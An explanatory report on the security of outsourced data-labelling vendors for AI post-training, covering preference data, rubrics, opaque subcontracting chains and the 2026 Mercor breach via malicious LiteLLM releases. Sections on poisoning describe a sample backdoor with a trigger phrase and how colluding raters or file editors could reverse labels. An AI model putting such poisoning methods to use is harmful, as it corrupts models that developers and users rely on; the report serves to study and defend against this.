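# Security of outsourced data-labelling vendors and their subcontractors in AI training

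## What do AI developers buy from data vendors, and how does it enter a model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It can then continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer (the company that trains the model) adds a second phase, post-training. Developers buy much of the human-made data for this phase, delivered as files, from data vendors, which recruit people to write examples, compare answers and build tasks. An annotator is anyone who does that work, whatever their employment status.

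### What the developer buys and where it goes

The oldest product is the demonstration, a prompt paired with a model answer that a person wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer uses these examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that each next word of the written answer becomes more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, puts the set used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, at about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used around a million, mostly written by other AI models. Lambert judges that machine-written demonstrations have largely replaced human-written ones, leaving people to write mainly those for the hardest problems.

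Preference data asks less of the annotator, who sees two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. A developer can use such pairs in two ways. The older way starts with a reward model, a separate model that learns to give any answer a score. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

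Equal scores give A a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives it about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, so a record that names the wrong winner pushes the gap between the scores in the wrong direction. In the next stage, policy optimisation, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards high-scoring answers. The annotators' choices therefore influence answers that no annotator saw. Lambert gives the target as the expected score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a larger β keeps the model closer to that point.

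Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same human preferences but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. So developers began paying professionals in other fields to write down what counts as good work, so that a model's output could be checked in those fields too.

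Such a checklist is called a rubric. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and style. Another language model can grade answers against the rubric. Models often draft rubrics too, so vendors who sell them compete with a cheap substitute.

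The most elaborate product is the graded task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe it as an instruction plus a grader, set inside an environment that determines what the model can do. In one of their examples, the model must build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score, so several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. They put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Developers also reuse successful attempts as demonstrations for fine-tuning.

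In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning scored by a program teaches judgement. These stages are less strictly ordered in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a continuing process in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models. A vendor may therefore be supplying data for several rounds of training at once.

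### The path of one preference pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the chip maker NVIDIA obtained its preference data. NVIDIA started with prompts written by real chatbot users, had 17 language models produce answers, and took two answers from different models for each prompt. It also filtered out unsafe content and personal information. The pairs came with written guidelines on what to look for and which items to skip. A developer working on its own product would usually want answers from the model it is training, which makes the material sent to the vendor more sensitive.

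Scale AI, an American data vendor, and Translated, a translation company, then took over. Scale AI supplied annotators for general questions, science and code, and Translated supplied them for other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Americans made up 57 per cent of the annotators on general questions but a quarter of those on code, where 20 per cent came from India and 15 per cent from Egypt.

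There can be another tier below the vendor. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators were contracted through Scale AI, and the support team at Remotasks handled their concerns. Remotasks is a labelling platform and a Scale AI subsidiary (Privacy International, *Humans in the AI loop*). In other supply chains, this tier may be an independent company.

Three to five annotators independently rated each HelpSteer3 pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both answers invalid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not use a chatbot. Vendors usually add their own reviewers at this stage. They deliver the data in instalments. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000 with weekly batches over about six weeks, in which the first batches were used to calibrate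 the work and were discarded more often than later ones.

At every handover somebody gains access to the pair. What a particular firm's staff can really do depends on its software and permissions, but the path itself opens these possibilities:

| Point on the path | Who could read the pair | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Package leaves the developer | Data team, operators of the transfer system | Prompts, answers, guidelines |
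| Vendor's platform | Project managers, engineers, administrators | The displayed instructions, the choice of annotators, stored items |
| Subcontractor | Local managers and support staff | Local instructions, the assignment of work |
| Annotator | The annotator, anyone using that account or watching the screen | The rating and its justification |
| Review | Reviewers and team leads | Corrected ratings, rejected items |
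| Delivery file | Whoever exports or stores it | Any number of ratings at once, after human review has ended |
| Developer's data store | Data engineers | Filter rules, surviving labels |
| Training run | Training engineers | Which version of the data the run loads |

NVIDIA applied its filter near the end of this process. Wang and colleagues dropped any pair that at least one annotator had marked invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. They kept pairs that averaged zero in the published dataset but did not use them to train the reward model.

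Suppose two raters are dishonest and the honest ones all prefer the first answer. At least one of the three surviving ratings must then be honest, and so −1 or lower, and the two-point limit stops the others from rising above +1. The best the dishonest raters can do is −1, +1 and +1, whose average rounds to zero. Reversing the verdict takes three colluding annotators on the same item, though a single annotator can delete the pair of answers by marking it invalid. The rule is therefore fairly strong against a rogue individual, but it doesn't help against somebody who can edit the delivery file, because that person can rewrite all the ratings together.

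A vendor can also affect the data without tampering with it. Scale AI's annotators gave mostly firm ratings, clustered around −2 and +2, while those from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less, and the ratings alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

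### Who sells the work

Outsourcing firms employ their annotators and usually seat them in offices. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) studied three centres in Kenya and Uganda run by Sama, a firm that labels data for AI systems, in *The poverty of ethical AI*. They found low wages, insecure work and tight supervision, and they describe a market in which small differences in unit cost can move a contract to another continent. But such a firm at least has known staff and premises, and they saw demanding work moving towards these centres because the centres could promise greater accuracy than the open platforms.

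Crowdwork platforms such as Remotasks and Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead post small paid jobs to a shifting pool of people who work from home. Privacy International reports that some projects reached workers only under code names such as "Crab Generation", and that many workers never learned whose model they were training. The code names hide the client's identity, but the items being labelled still reach many people. On some platforms, a task returns to the pool when a worker runs out of time, and the next person to claim it sees the same items.

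Marketplaces for paid experts recruit by profession. The most prominent is Mercor, founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. The feature that 凤凰网 translated follows a laid-off content writer, whom it calls Katya. She found Mercor through another company's job advertisement, and an AI interviewed her. Her contract required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for a customer the managers called only "the client". Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. The project stopped two days after she started.

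These businesses overlap. Scale AI sells projects to developers and also owns a crowdwork platform. Barber and Denain list Mercor among the older data providers that now also sell reinforcement learning environments. One founder told them that such firms mainly contribute people, since they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

Expert work pays far more than commodity labelling. Privacy International reports pay as low as $2 an hour, in figures from 2023 and 2024, for Kenyan annotators doing tasks such as picking out pedestrians in a video. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each. Top rates are much higher, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. High pay does not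 guarantee job security, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

The two kinds of work also need different checks. A developer can buy five opinions on a pair of chatbot answers and compare them, as NVIDIA did. Having five lawyers each write the same rubric would cost much more, and their rubrics would probably differ for good reasons. Expert data therefore tends to depend on one author and a reviewer, and it may take someone with the same training to judge whether the author was honest. A mistake in a grader also has a wider effect than a mistake in a single rating, because it affects the score of every attempt at the task.

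### Confidentiality, label integrity and poisoning

Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. A vendor's files can expose the output of an unreleased model, and the instructions show what the developer wants it to do next. Barber and Denain say one reason labs build environments themselves is to keep their training priorities secret.

Label integrity means that the delivered data records honest judgements and that nobody has altered it on the way. Either condition can fail without the other. If an annotator clicks at random or copies a chatbot's opinion, the labels are worthless even when the file arrives unaltered. An administrator who swaps two columns corrupts labels that annotators made honestly.

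A thief who copies a preference dataset breaches its confidentiality and may give a competitor something valuable, but the original labels stay the same, so the theft doesn't change what the model learns. The integrity of the data can also be breached without a leak, because an annotator with authorised access can rate items falsely. Encryption and access limits keep outsiders from reading or editing a file, but they cannot verify that an authorised person's ratings are sincere. An intruder who can both read and write files threatens both confidentiality and integrity, so investigators need to ask about write access even when the visible damage is a theft. So far the known cases at vendors are thefts, while the evidence for tampering comes from experiments.

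In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately puts chosen examples into training data to change how the trained model behaves. Honest mistakes do not count, however damaging. The change may affect every user. For instance, if an attacker marked the longer answer as better in enough pairs, the model would become long-winded.

A backdoor is behaviour taught by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add to a set of demonstrations a batch of prompts containing the trigger phrase "marmalade lighthouse", each with a sound answer that ends with a fact about penguins. If the attack works, the trained model answers ordinary questions normally but adds a penguin fact whenever the phrase appears. A developer who tested the model on thousands of ordinary questions would see nothing wrong, because none of them would contain the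 phrase.

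## Who actually does the labelling, and how much of the chain can a developer see?

If a developer found the penguin backdoor in its model, it would want a list of everyone who could have added those examples. It would know the vendor, because it signed a contract with it. But the vendor may have passed the work to a smaller firm, which may have passed it to people working at home. Outsiders who try to trace such chains usually lose track after a step or two. Developers can see further, but there is little public evidence of how far. The best evidence comes from a few chains that researchers and journalists have traced down to the annotators.

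### The vendors that outsiders can name

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), Silva mapped the vendors of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies. Silva used only public material, such as media reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications, and found at least 30 vendors. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those three counts add up to 48, so some vendors must serve competing developers, and a break-in at one of them could expose several customers.

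These figures are minimums, because any vendor that no journalist, union or press release has mentioned would be missing from the map. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. Public evidence of a business relationship may also be out of date or disputed. When Silva asked Scale AI about Amazon, for example, the company did not confirm that Amazon was a client. Twenty of the 30 vendors have their headquarters in the United States, but a vendor's headquarters is a poor guide to where its annotators live.

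For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to study firms lower down the chain. They identified 17 that annotate data or screen online posts, with a reach across 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The facts came from company websites, but the researchers needed workers' knowledge to find the right firms, since companies change their names and some describe this work only as "call centre services". They found sizes for only ten firms and client information for seven. Some of the sizes can't be right. Africashore is listed with more than three million employees, and Teleperformance Nigeria with 410,000, which is presumably the parent group's worldwide headcount.

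Developers could fill many of these gaps by publishing what they know, but in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models, according to Silva. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about openness. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists all three among the companies that wrote their own reports for the index, and they could have named the services in those reports. Three of the questions concern the five largest sources of human-made data, the instructions behind it, and the annotators' pay, location and protections. Training data was one of the most opaque topics, and the average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Even full answers would leave out much of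 the chain, because none of the three questions covers a vendor's subcontractors.

A company that refuses to publish its vendors' names still knows them, but the people who train its models may not. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* summarises a Rest of World interview in which the sociologist Antonio Casilli said that people he had interviewed at big companies sometimes did not know when they were using such workers, or how many.

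### From Paris to Antananarivo

The chain between French AI start-ups and annotators in Madagascar is unusually well documented because one research team interviewed people at both ends. *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, published in The Conversation, describes the research. The team first interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Paris firms and learned that most of the data work went to Malagasy contractors. It then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies in Madagascar, and 296 data workers answered a questionnaire.

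In this chain, the French start-up is the developer and tier 1 is a Malagasy company. The clients manage the outsourced workforce almost directly, by installing middle managers who look after the start-up's interests. Such a client can know where the work is done, who supervises it and probably who many of the annotators are, while a developer that buys from a crowdwork platform has no comparable knowledge of its workforce.

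Developers can see less of the chain at tier 2. When established firms run short of staff, they pass work down to informal businesses, a practice that *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) calls cascade subcontracting. Some of these businesses start when a worker with a strong reputation on an international platform wins tasks there and shares them among relatives and friends, in a living room or a cybercafé, without formally employing anyone. The platform's records could then show one excellent annotator where there are several people, most of whom never agreed to its terms.

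Tubaro and colleagues also found workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watching camera footage from some French retail chains and spotting shoplifters. The cameras were meant to recognise suspects and alert the guards automatically. The workers were monitoring shops live, not producing training data, but the case shows how a supplier that advertises automation can hide a whole tier of the supply chain, including people who can see the customer's data.

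Tubaro and colleagues found that companies with confidential material tend to choose firms with offices and managers over open platforms, but the chain can still be long. One worker in France checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client was an American technology company, which used a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website, a Spanish subcontractor did the recruiting, and a contractor in Italy managed the day-to-day work. The Spanish firm presumably knew who the worker was and the Italian one how the work was going, while the finished judgements went to the platform. An investigator might need records from all of them to connect one judgement with one person, and each firm would answer to a different country's law.

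Other lower tiers are much more orderly. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of annotators in India, describes a company called Data Futures, whose head office in Bangalore wins projects and passes them to six affiliated centres in smaller cities and towns. The study draws on fieldwork at two of these centres, where annotators worked under a defined hierarchy of roles. A client who visited only the head office would not see where the labelling happens, but the centres do have fixed locations.

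### A vendor that did not know its own annotators

Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company, labels data for AI developers and gives the work to people affected by conflict. It hires annotators directly in Bulgaria. Elsewhere, mostly in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, it subcontracts to charities and small firms, which hand the tasks to freelancers in their own networks. *Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the company for Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions. Humans in the Loop had about 125 active annotators per quarter, and in 2023 more than half of its workers were in Syria. One subcontractor supplied between 46 and 71 workers a quarter in 2024.

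When the evaluation began in 2024, Humans in the Loop had written rules for its subcontractors but no reliable way to check that they followed them. Subcontractors were supposed to give each annotator a form with the project's terms, but nobody verified that they did. Some annotators had no way to contact the company directly. In late 2024, the company began asking a random sample of at least a tenth of its workers each quarter what they had actually received. The first round showed that workers in some places could be losing up to 40 per cent of their expected pay to deductions before it reached them.

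Humans in the Loop changed its procedures during the evaluation. Subcontractors must now pass on the details of every new annotator, and the company gives each annotator a company email address. Each annotator signs and returns a form that includes the project's data security requirements, and the company compares the form with its own project records. It pays the subcontractor only after any discrepancies are resolved.

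A willing vendor can therefore go from a vague idea of its second tier to a list of names in about a year. This is a modest clerical job with 125 annotators, but it would be much harder for a platform with hundreds of thousands. The evaluation concerned what the vendor could see. Humans in the Loop counts HP and Oracle among its clients, but Alyanak and colleagues did not examine whether those companies receive any of the names.

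### Transcribing for an unknown client

Appen, an Australian data vendor, says it has a workforce of a million people. Reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found that US military agencies awarded the company $17 million in contracts between 2005 and 2020. Their investigation, Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), covers speech and language projects. On three of them, between 2015 and 2017, Appen supplied language data files for a "tactical language interpreter" as a subcontractor, so it worked for another company rather than directly for the military. One of these subcontracts named the Rivet Joint, a surveillance aircraft.

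Two other contracts involved the Somali language. Appen's managers thought sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so they looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of these workers, whom the reporters call Ismail, lived in a refugee camp in north-west Kenya and transcribed short, unconnected clips from news reports and public meetings. He did not know who the client was and could not see the project manager's real name on the platform.

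Appen's managers did not know much more. All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said the company closely guarded the specifics of military projects. One, who ran teams of Somali transcribers, understood the technical aims but did not always know why the client wanted the data.

The reporters could not establish that Ismail's tasks were for the military, or what the military did with the data it bought. Most of the military units to which they sent freedom of information requests did not reply or said they had no records, and one returned 720 blacked-out pages, so it is unclear whether the buyers knew where Appen's transcribers lived. Appen also sells ready-made datasets, and customers who buy them cannot choose the annotators or watch them work because the labelling is already finished.

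### Why the tiers know so little about each other

Much of the secrecy comes from clients. Google reportedly left the vendor Scale AI in 2025 to keep its strategy and data from Meta, which had announced it would buy 49 per cent of Scale. Project code names also help keep clients' work secret. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found one, "Spoofy Doo", on a platform run by the vendor Telus, which paid Egyptians $50 to record videos resembling security camera footage for an unnamed customer. Platforms can work without this secrecy. Toloka, another crowdwork platform, used to show which company had commissioned each task, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) used this to discover that gig workers were helping to train facial recognition for two Russian firms. Other clients have probably noticed that this openness exposed those firms.

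Non-disclosure agreements stop annotators from telling developers what they can't see of the labelling chain. Dias reports that workers often have to sign one when they accept a task, and Appen's terms forbid them to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups. In the African survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 respondents named strict confidentiality agreements as a problem, and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. The agreements give a vendor some legal recourse against people who leak. They may also discourage annotators from reporting a suspicious instruction or a stranger using a colleague's account, especially if they can contact only the subcontractor.

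Vendors may keep quiet about their subcontractors because a client who knew which firm did the work could hire it directly. That motive is a reasonable guess, but the secrecy is better documented. When Alyanak and colleagues searched for outsourcing firms that do data work, they left out those offering annotation through undisclosed partners. They also found that the firms treated much of the information about their clients as confidential.

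Names cause confusion even when nobody is hiding anything. The platform Alignerr belongs to Labelbox, and OneForma belongs to Centific. Mindrift is a subsidiary of Toloka, which passed from the Russian company Yandex to the Dutch group Nebius, according to another Pulitzer Center investigation. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists Appen, Clickworker and UHRS as platforms through which people find tasks, but Silva describes UHRS as a Microsoft-hosted system that connects to the other two. An annotator who says "I worked on UHRS" may therefore have left out the vendor. Some African outsourcing firms call annotators customer service representatives in their contracts.

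The chain can also change faster than anyone maps it. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen and moved the work to "new suppliers". Appen, which depended on Google for about 30 per cent of its revenue, cut staff. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that when the outsourcing company Cognizant stopped screening posts for Meta, most of the workers it transferred in Hyderabad went to another large subcontractor. A list of legal entities would show a new supplier there, even though many of the same people were still doing the work.

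Keeping the client's name from annotators makes it harder for an outsider to find the people who work on a particular model. The protection is limited, since Dias reached workers by joining the online groups where they help each other with tasks. Keeping subcontractors and annotators secret from the developer helps the vendor's business and, to some extent, protects annotators' privacy, but the developer then cannot say who had access to its data. A developer could keep its code names and still insist on knowing which subcontractors and annotators the vendor uses.

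### What a full map would contain

For each batch of data, a developer would need to know five things about every tier of the chain. The public record gives a rough idea of which of these things developers know.

| Part of the map | Why an investigator would want it | What developers are known to have |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity, with dates | To know whom to question, and whose contract applies | The direct vendor; lower tiers only if the vendor discloses them |
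| Site | To check who could enter the room or use the network | Good knowledge in the Malagasy offices that French clients help to manage; little for home workers |
| Country | To know which laws and local pressures apply | Sometimes a breakdown, as NVIDIA published for its preference data |
| Named annotator | To find everything one person touched | Unclear; Humans in the Loop now has its subcontractors' names, but nothing shows that clients do |
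| Tools | To know which software could read or change an item | Their own labelling software, if they supply it; rarely what else the annotator uses |

The entries in the right-hand column are cautious because developers disclose so little, and some may have much better records than they make public. A developer whose contract lets it approve subcontractors would also know the names of those below the vendor.

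A map of the labelling chain can look complete and still contain wrong entries. Tubaro and colleagues report that one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, and that some workers in the country got around such limits with scripts or disguised their location with a virtual private network. The registered account holder may also rent out or share the account. Of 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 30 did at least part of the job remotely, so an office address would have covered only some of the places where they could open the data.

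The tools that labellers use are probably the hardest part of the chain to record. Dias found that Brazilians classifying posts for Meta through Appen had to get through 40 an hour, and that many used ChatGPT to help. The labelling platform's log could show a human account entering each answer at a plausible speed, without showing that a chatbot had supplied the answer or that the text had gone to another company.

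Most of this evidence comes from research on working conditions, which is only partly relevant to security. The pay audit at Humans in the Loop found that the company did not know what its subcontractors' workers were earning. It did not test whether anyone could alter the labels, and a firm can supervise quality closely while neglecting pay. Low pay might tempt someone to sell data, but it is not evidence that anyone did. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues their contract length, 15 had contracts shorter than three months. High turnover means employers have many accounts to open and close, but the survey did not cover whether they closed them. The sample is also a poor guide to labelling, because only 21 of the 81 respondents had done any, and most were out of work when they answered.

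Clients ask some vendors about security directly. Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that the screening covers working conditions. Microsoft also reviews the labelling vendors in its marketplace, but its criteria are unclear.

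## How have data vendors been breached so far?

The best-documented breach of a data vendor happened in March 2026 at Mercor, the marketplace that hired Katya to write prompts and rubrics. The attackers got in through a piece of free software that Mercor and thousands of other companies used.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a software library that lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports nearly 95 million downloads a month. Programmers usually get it from PyPI, Python's public package index. Many set up their systems to fetch the newest version automatically, which means trusting whoever can publish under LiteLLM's name.

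In March, a hacking group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's own release process. The group had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its automated builds. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written while the investigation was still under way, the group likely used credentials stolen in that attack to take over a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI account.

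The two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, searched the computers they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and remote login keys, and sent what they found to a server outside LiteLLM's control. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first alerted PyPI to the release, found that 1.82.8 contained a file that ran automatically, even if the victim never started a program that used LiteLLM.

Accounts of the timing differ. LiteLLM says the first upload was at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, adds that the packages were deleted by 16:00. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the releases to 27 March and says one of the lawsuits against Mercor gives the same date. The 27th can't be right, because FutureSearch was posting updates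 about the attack on the afternoon of the 24th.

Companies that had set their systems to use a specific older version of LiteLLM were safe. Mercor presumably had a system that fetched the newest version during the attack, either directly or because another program depended on LiteLLM.

### A week inside Mercor

PyPI removed the packages within hours, but the stolen credentials still worked. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts that the state of Massachusetts published, the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. (The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy.) Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly. It may have acted quickly once it noticed, but the intruder had access for a week, which is a long time.

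In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, a running log of the attacks for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Hartman (2026) relays a report that the attackers got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives staff a private connection to company systems. Mercor has not named the credential in its notices. Hartman also summarises the security company Wiz's findings on what TeamPCP did after other thefts. The group used a program to check which stolen keys still worked, and within 24 hours of finding one that did, it was mapping the victim's cloud storage, databases and servers.

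Mercor confirmed the incident on 31 March, calling itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Hartman describes Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. The total number of victims is uncertain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* gives a figure of over 2,500, but this comes from an AI-generated summary.

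By then Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, had claimed the theft on its website. TeamPCP is thought to have been working with Lapsus$, though Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, found it unclear how the gang had obtained the data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. It published its own findings on 25 June, after an investigation with the forensics firm Mandiant and the security consultancy Latacora. The two accounts overlap less than the news coverage suggests:

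| | What Mercor has confirmed | What the attackers or plaintiffs claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Access between 24 and 30 March | Intrusion on or about 24 March |
| Total taken | Data downloaded, no amount given | Up to four terabytes |
| Contractors' data | Sensitive information of "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents; more than 40,000 people affected |
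| Source code | Nothing stated | 939 gigabytes |
| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact | Samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets |
| Changes to data | Nothing stated | No such claim reported |

The four-terabyte figure in press reports and court filings comes from Lapsus$, the gang that was trying to sell the data and had good reason to exaggerate the amount. The Next Web reports that Mercor itself found that about four terabytes had been exposed, and refers to court filings as well as the hackers. But Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about one of the suits, explains that the complaint took its figures from public reporting, which goes back to Lapsus$. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported a smaller claim, of hundreds of gigabytes, from the gang's website.

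The accounts of how many people were affected are easier to reconcile. If the plaintiffs are right, 40,000 people were affected, about 0.8 per cent of five million, which Mercor could fairly call a very limited subset. Even so, those people's Social Security numbers or passport scans might be for sale.

Customer data matters most to the developers. In its update, Mercor (2026) says that many customers operate on their own platforms, so its systems held little to steal. This is plausible, because annotators in such an arrangement log in to software that the developer controls, and the prompts and ratings never reach the vendor's servers. However, the arrangement does not necessarily protect discussions about a project. TechInformed points out that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools for its projects, and people use such tools to share instructions and answer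 annotators' questions. An intruder who could read those exchanges could learn a developer's training priorities without obtaining a finished dataset.

An intruder with the right account could also have edited instructions, rubrics or ratings, but it is not known whether this one could. A stolen key gives its holder the original owner's permissions, which for a cloud account often include write access. Mercor has described only downloads and has not said publicly whether the investigators looked for changes. It did share separate findings with each customer, so the developers may know more.

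Mercor's listed fixes include an audit of all outside software, regular key replacement, tighter network rules, round-the-clock monitoring and ongoing testing by independent researchers. These should make another break-in less likely, but they would not reveal a rubric that was altered during the last one.

### Meta left and the others stayed

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely within days, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported, citing Wired. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship as part of its security review.

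OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated. According to DigitalToday, the company said that no user data had leaked but that it was checking whether its own training data had been exposed. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, though The Next Web's summary of events lists it among the companies investigating. The security firm Halborn later claimed in *Explained* (2026) that the stolen data included Anthropic's naming conventions, and that outsiders used these to reach Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. That claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, the access to Mythos would be the clearest harm to a developer so far from a breach at a data vendor.

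Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, written two weeks later, Dina (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers and says Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

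Contractors began suing Mercor the day after it confirmed the breach, when Lisa Gill filed a class action in California on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four such cases in the same federal district that month, and PYMNTS counted at least seven in all by 23 April. The plaintiffs argue that Mercor failed to protect their data. Some also allege that it monitored contractors, passed their data to clients and trained AI systems on their interview recordings without properly telling them. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. The suits concern the annotators' personal information, so developers may not learn anything about their training data even if the plaintiffs win.

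None of this slowed Mercor's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2 billion by June 2026. In November it raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce, at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from October 2025. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, notes that the company received less than the full $750 million because some of it went to buying employees' shares, and Mercor has not said how much.

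The funding may mean that customers examined the breach and were satisfied, but it may equally mean that they had no better supplier, since few firms can provide thousands of lawyers and doctors at short notice. Investors were in any case pricing demand for expert data and had no obvious reason to care whether a rubric had been altered in March.

Mercor's chief executive announced the same funding round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which describes a plan to sell to ordinary companies as well as AI labs. Both groups of customers would draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. Sharing these is efficient, but it also means that one break-in could reach more customers than the last one did.

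### LiteLLM again, in October

LiteLLM, the tool that let the intruders into Mercor, was compromised again seven months later. LiteLLM held security certificates at the time of the first attack and had since moved to a release process with stronger checks. But in May an employee mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. According to LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), somebody used the key in October, which led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and to another malicious release on 21 October.

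This upload stayed on PyPI for about two hours, three times as long as the one in March. Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. It isn't publicly known whether any data vendor was a victim. Mercor had said in June that it was auditing its outside software, and this attack would be a good test of that audit.

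### Open documents, leaked accounts and curious annotators

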